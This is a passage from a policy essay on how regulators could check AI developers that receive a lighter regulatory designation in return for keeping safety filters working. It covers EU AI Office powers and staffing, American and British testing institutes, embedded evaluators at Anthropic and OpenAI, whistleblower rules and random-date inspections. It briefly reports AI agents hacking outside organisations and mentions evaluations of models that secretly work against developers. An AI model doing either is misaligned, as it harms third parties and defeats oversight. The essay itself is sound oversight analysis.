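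Security could also cost more than the 40% allows. A regulator that holds secret test requests and the details of companies' filters is an obvious target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. One involved the theft of a key for using public models, and the other involved systematic probing of METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The EU AI Office

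The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having the necessary powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider for refusing to provide the information or access. Most providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

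The European Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would be less useful for a model with a lighter designation. The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model. A model outside the systemic-risk class has fewer obligations to check, and the Commission cannot use Article 92 to investigate its risks. A law that created lighter designations should therefore let the regulator evaluate a designated model at any time, without first suspecting a breach. It should also let the regulator open test accounts under false names, which a developer's terms of service might forbid.

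The AI Office still prefers to start with technical dialogue, and the European Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office followed this order after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and then sent formal requests. It also reported that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

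Dialogue saves staff time and probably gets engineers to speak more freely. It works better for disagreements about how to measure a risk than for a weakened filter, because users keep getting dangerous answers while the two sides talk. The sample condition for a biology classifier gives the developer two days to restore the filter or block the subject, and the regulator could hold its dialogue after that.

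The EU's AI Office is small for its job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number in AI safety slightly higher, at more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds.

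Policing 20 lighter designations would take about 29 people, or 40% of the two relevant teams' combined staff. Those teams are already busy. In August the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers, according to the news site Forkast. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, Uuk reports. If the office cannot yet check the declarations of companies in the heavier class, it should not take on a lighter class that needs even more checking.

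The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts for the office's existing tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than twice the size of the two teams today, and the recommendation covers duties that do not include lighter designations.

The EU AI Office may be unable to fill posts even when it has the money for them. Soon after the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the office's employees had left for the UK's AI Security Institute that year. The institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and was free of much of the usual government bureaucracy.

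Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the models discussed here come from American companies, so revoking a model's lighter designation could lead to a trade dispute.

### The American and British institutes

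The US testing centre CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested safeguards more closely than most public bodies, but neither is a regulator. They cannot order a developer to hand over a model or restore a filter, so they depend on companies' cooperation.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not enforce them. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor in fiscal year 2024. The centre does not appear to publish its staff numbers. In June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that his order divided the testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. The request covers only new models, so a company would not have to tell anyone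 if it relaxed the filter on an existing model.

Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI later published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the instruction either did not cover those models or did not last. A government can have good reasons to keep a weak filter's details secret, but if it also hides whether a filter passed its evaluation, customers and other governments cannot tell whether they can still trust a designation.

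The UK institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff by its own account. Its access to models has depended on the US government as well as on the developers. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An informal request like this could cut off access for a regulator with no legal right to the model. A country that relies on American models should make continued access a condition of the lighter designation.

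### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. A regulator with few staff might be tempted to rely on similar assessors, although neither arrangement involves a lighter designation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

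These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

The first reports under the newer terms show that such assessors can publish conclusions a developer might not like, but may have to withhold important evidence. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping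 other AI developers. Readers knew that redactions had affected the report, but could not check the reasoning.

Redactions might do less damage in a report on a weakened filter. A sentence such as "the filter now misses 4% of harmful virology requests, up from 1%" would not help a competitor build a better model. But it might help an attacker decide which product to target, so a company could still argue for removing it. Giving the regulator the unredacted report and letting it decide what to publish would solve this problem.

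OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own scope:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
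- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's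 board receives the full findings.

Apollo Research's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it would be a serious obstacle in a rollback investigation, where the best early evidence might be an engineer mentioning that somebody had raised a threshold.

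Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give assessors employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Both criticisms seem fair, although six weeks of limited access is more than outsiders had before.

METR, Apollo and Transluce mostly look for models that misbehave, not for filters that have become weaker. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that would be better suited to checking a biology filter. Checking a filter is in some ways easier than looking for misbehaviour. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to talk of auditing companies' claims about it. A claim that a filter misses at most 1% of a set of requests is much easier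 to audit.

### Inspectors who answer to a regulator

Anthropic compares its METR arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

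METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, more than the AI Office's €46.5 million at the time of Transformer's comparison. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If it found that Anthropic had loosened a filter, it could publish the finding but could not make Anthropic tighten the filter again.

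Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants have access that sounds almost identical to METR's. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires plants to give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" and forbids staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Unlike METR, the inspectors work for the NRC, which can fine the plant or order it to shut down. The NRC also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

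Bank examiners have similar authority, but the public learns much less from them.

| | Chosen by | Access | Publication | If they find a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Public report; Anthropic can redact | METR can publish it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Agreed models and documents, for six weeks | Public report; OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce can tell a board committee and publish, within limits |
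| Nuclear resident inspectors | The NRC | Like regular plant employees | Mostly public, except for security matters | The NRC can fine the plant or order changes |
| Resident bank examiners | The bank regulator | The bank's records and staff | Confidential | The regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business |

None of these inspectors supervises a lighter designation. The best arrangement for doing so would combine the nuclear inspectors' authority with METR's habit of publishing. The regulator could appoint people from METR or SecureBio, who already have the skills, and charge the developer for their time. They would report to the regulator first, and the developer could ask for redactions but not impose them. METR already gives the AI Office technical help, so this would be a modest change. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators,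 including their funding and independence.

Oversight by a regulator does not guarantee that anybody acts on the problems it finds. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had found the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations of AI may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. It would help to give the regulator a deadline for responding to each adverse finding and publishing its response.

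### Whistleblowers

An engineer who sees a colleague loosen a filter may know months before any inspector does. Receiving a tip takes few of the regulator's resources, although someone still has to investigate it.

Mätzler notes that employees in the EU can report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation against people, including contractors, who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. If a whistleblower loses their job after reporting, the employer has to prove there was another reason.

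The special protections in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, cover fewer people, namely employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

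An engineer in charge of a biology classifier would probably qualify, but a salesperson who learned that the company was quietly giving some customers an unfiltered model might not. Contractors do not qualify, although they were among the people best placed to notice that Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms.

The two systems also leave a gap for engineers in the United States, where most of those who maintain American companies' filters presumably work. They can send a tip to the AI Office, but the European ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against an American employer, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those to whom employees can report with protection. A Californian engineer who reported a rollback only to the AI Office would be taking a considerable personal risk.

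Both systems also mainly protect reports of illegal or very dangerous conduct, and loosening a filter may not be either. A law on lighter designations should protect employees and contractors who report any suspected breach of a designation's conditions. The regulator should also give each developer's staff a plain summary of those conditions, because staff who don't know them cannot report a breach.

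### Inspections on a known schedule

A regulator with only 29 people could not monitor 20 models continuously, so it would have to choose when to check them. Research on air pollution suggests that it should keep the dates of those checks secret.

Many US air monitors for fine particles have run only one day in six, on a calendar that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite readings over these monitors on days when they ran and days when they did not. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference would suggest that people were responding to the calendar. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when an area was at high risk of violating the standards, and local governments issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

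An area that meets the standards avoids stricter rules, which somewhat resembles receiving a lighter designation. But the status applies to a whole area rather than one company, and nobody in Zou's study had weakened a promised safeguard.

The average gap of 1.6% is small, partly because a city can't easily reduce its pollution for a single day. A developer can tighten a filter in seconds and loosen it again after the test, so the gap for AI could be far larger. But the developer would need several employees to keep quiet about an obvious deception, whereas a city can time its pollution warnings without breaking any rule.

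Testing on random dates solves part of the problem. Suppose a developer loosens its filter on 30 days of the year. Four tests on random days would have about a 29% chance of falling on at least one of them, and 52 tests would have about a 99% chance. But with 52 tests, the regulator would probably have to make each one smaller, and a small test can miss a modest decline, so it makes sense to run small tests often and the full set less often.

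### Whether the full duties would be simpler

A sceptic could argue that a regulator with 29 experts, secret test requests and on-site inspectors does not need lighter designations. It could put every advanced model in the heavier class, with the full duties, and avoid arguments about what counts as a rollback.

The work of assessing an application can outweigh the staff time a lighter designation saves in its first year. The usual argument for the lighter designation is that a few targeted checks take less work than supervising every duty. In the example, policing it takes about 1.45 staff per model, compared with an assumed three for a fully regulated model. However, the table leaves out the work of assessing the original application. If that takes two person-years, the lighter designation requires 3.45 person-years in the first year, compared with three for full regulation. If a renewal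 takes only half a person-year, the lighter designation requires less staff time over two years, at 5.4 person-years compared with six.

Few models stay at the frontier for two years. Anthropic had released two successors to Fable 5 within six months. If each new model needed a fresh decision, the regulator would spend much of its time on new applications. Full supervision also involves extra work when a new model arrives, so counting this work only against the lighter class may be somewhat unfair. Even so, it seems doubtful that the lighter class would save the regulator work when a company replaces its models every few months.

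Developers are more likely to save money. In the heavier class, they have to evaluate the model, assess its risks and write long reports. In the lighter class, the regulator does more of the checking, so part of the cost moves from the company to the taxpayer. The regulator could recover it through a fee. If each of the 29 employees costs €150,000 a year, the fee would be about €217,500 per model, plus a charge for the application. Large AI companies could easily afford this. A developer that would rather accept the full duties than pay the fee probably had little to gain from the lighter designation.

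The sceptic's argument is strongest where the regulator has no experts yet. The regulator would need experts for either class, and the heavier class at least obliges companies to produce evidence that new staff can learn from. The argument is weaker where a regulator already supervises the heavier class well and a developer has one or two safeguards that a tester can measure. Even then, the regulator should grant only as many lighter designations as it can check. A regulator with ten people to spare could check about seven models.
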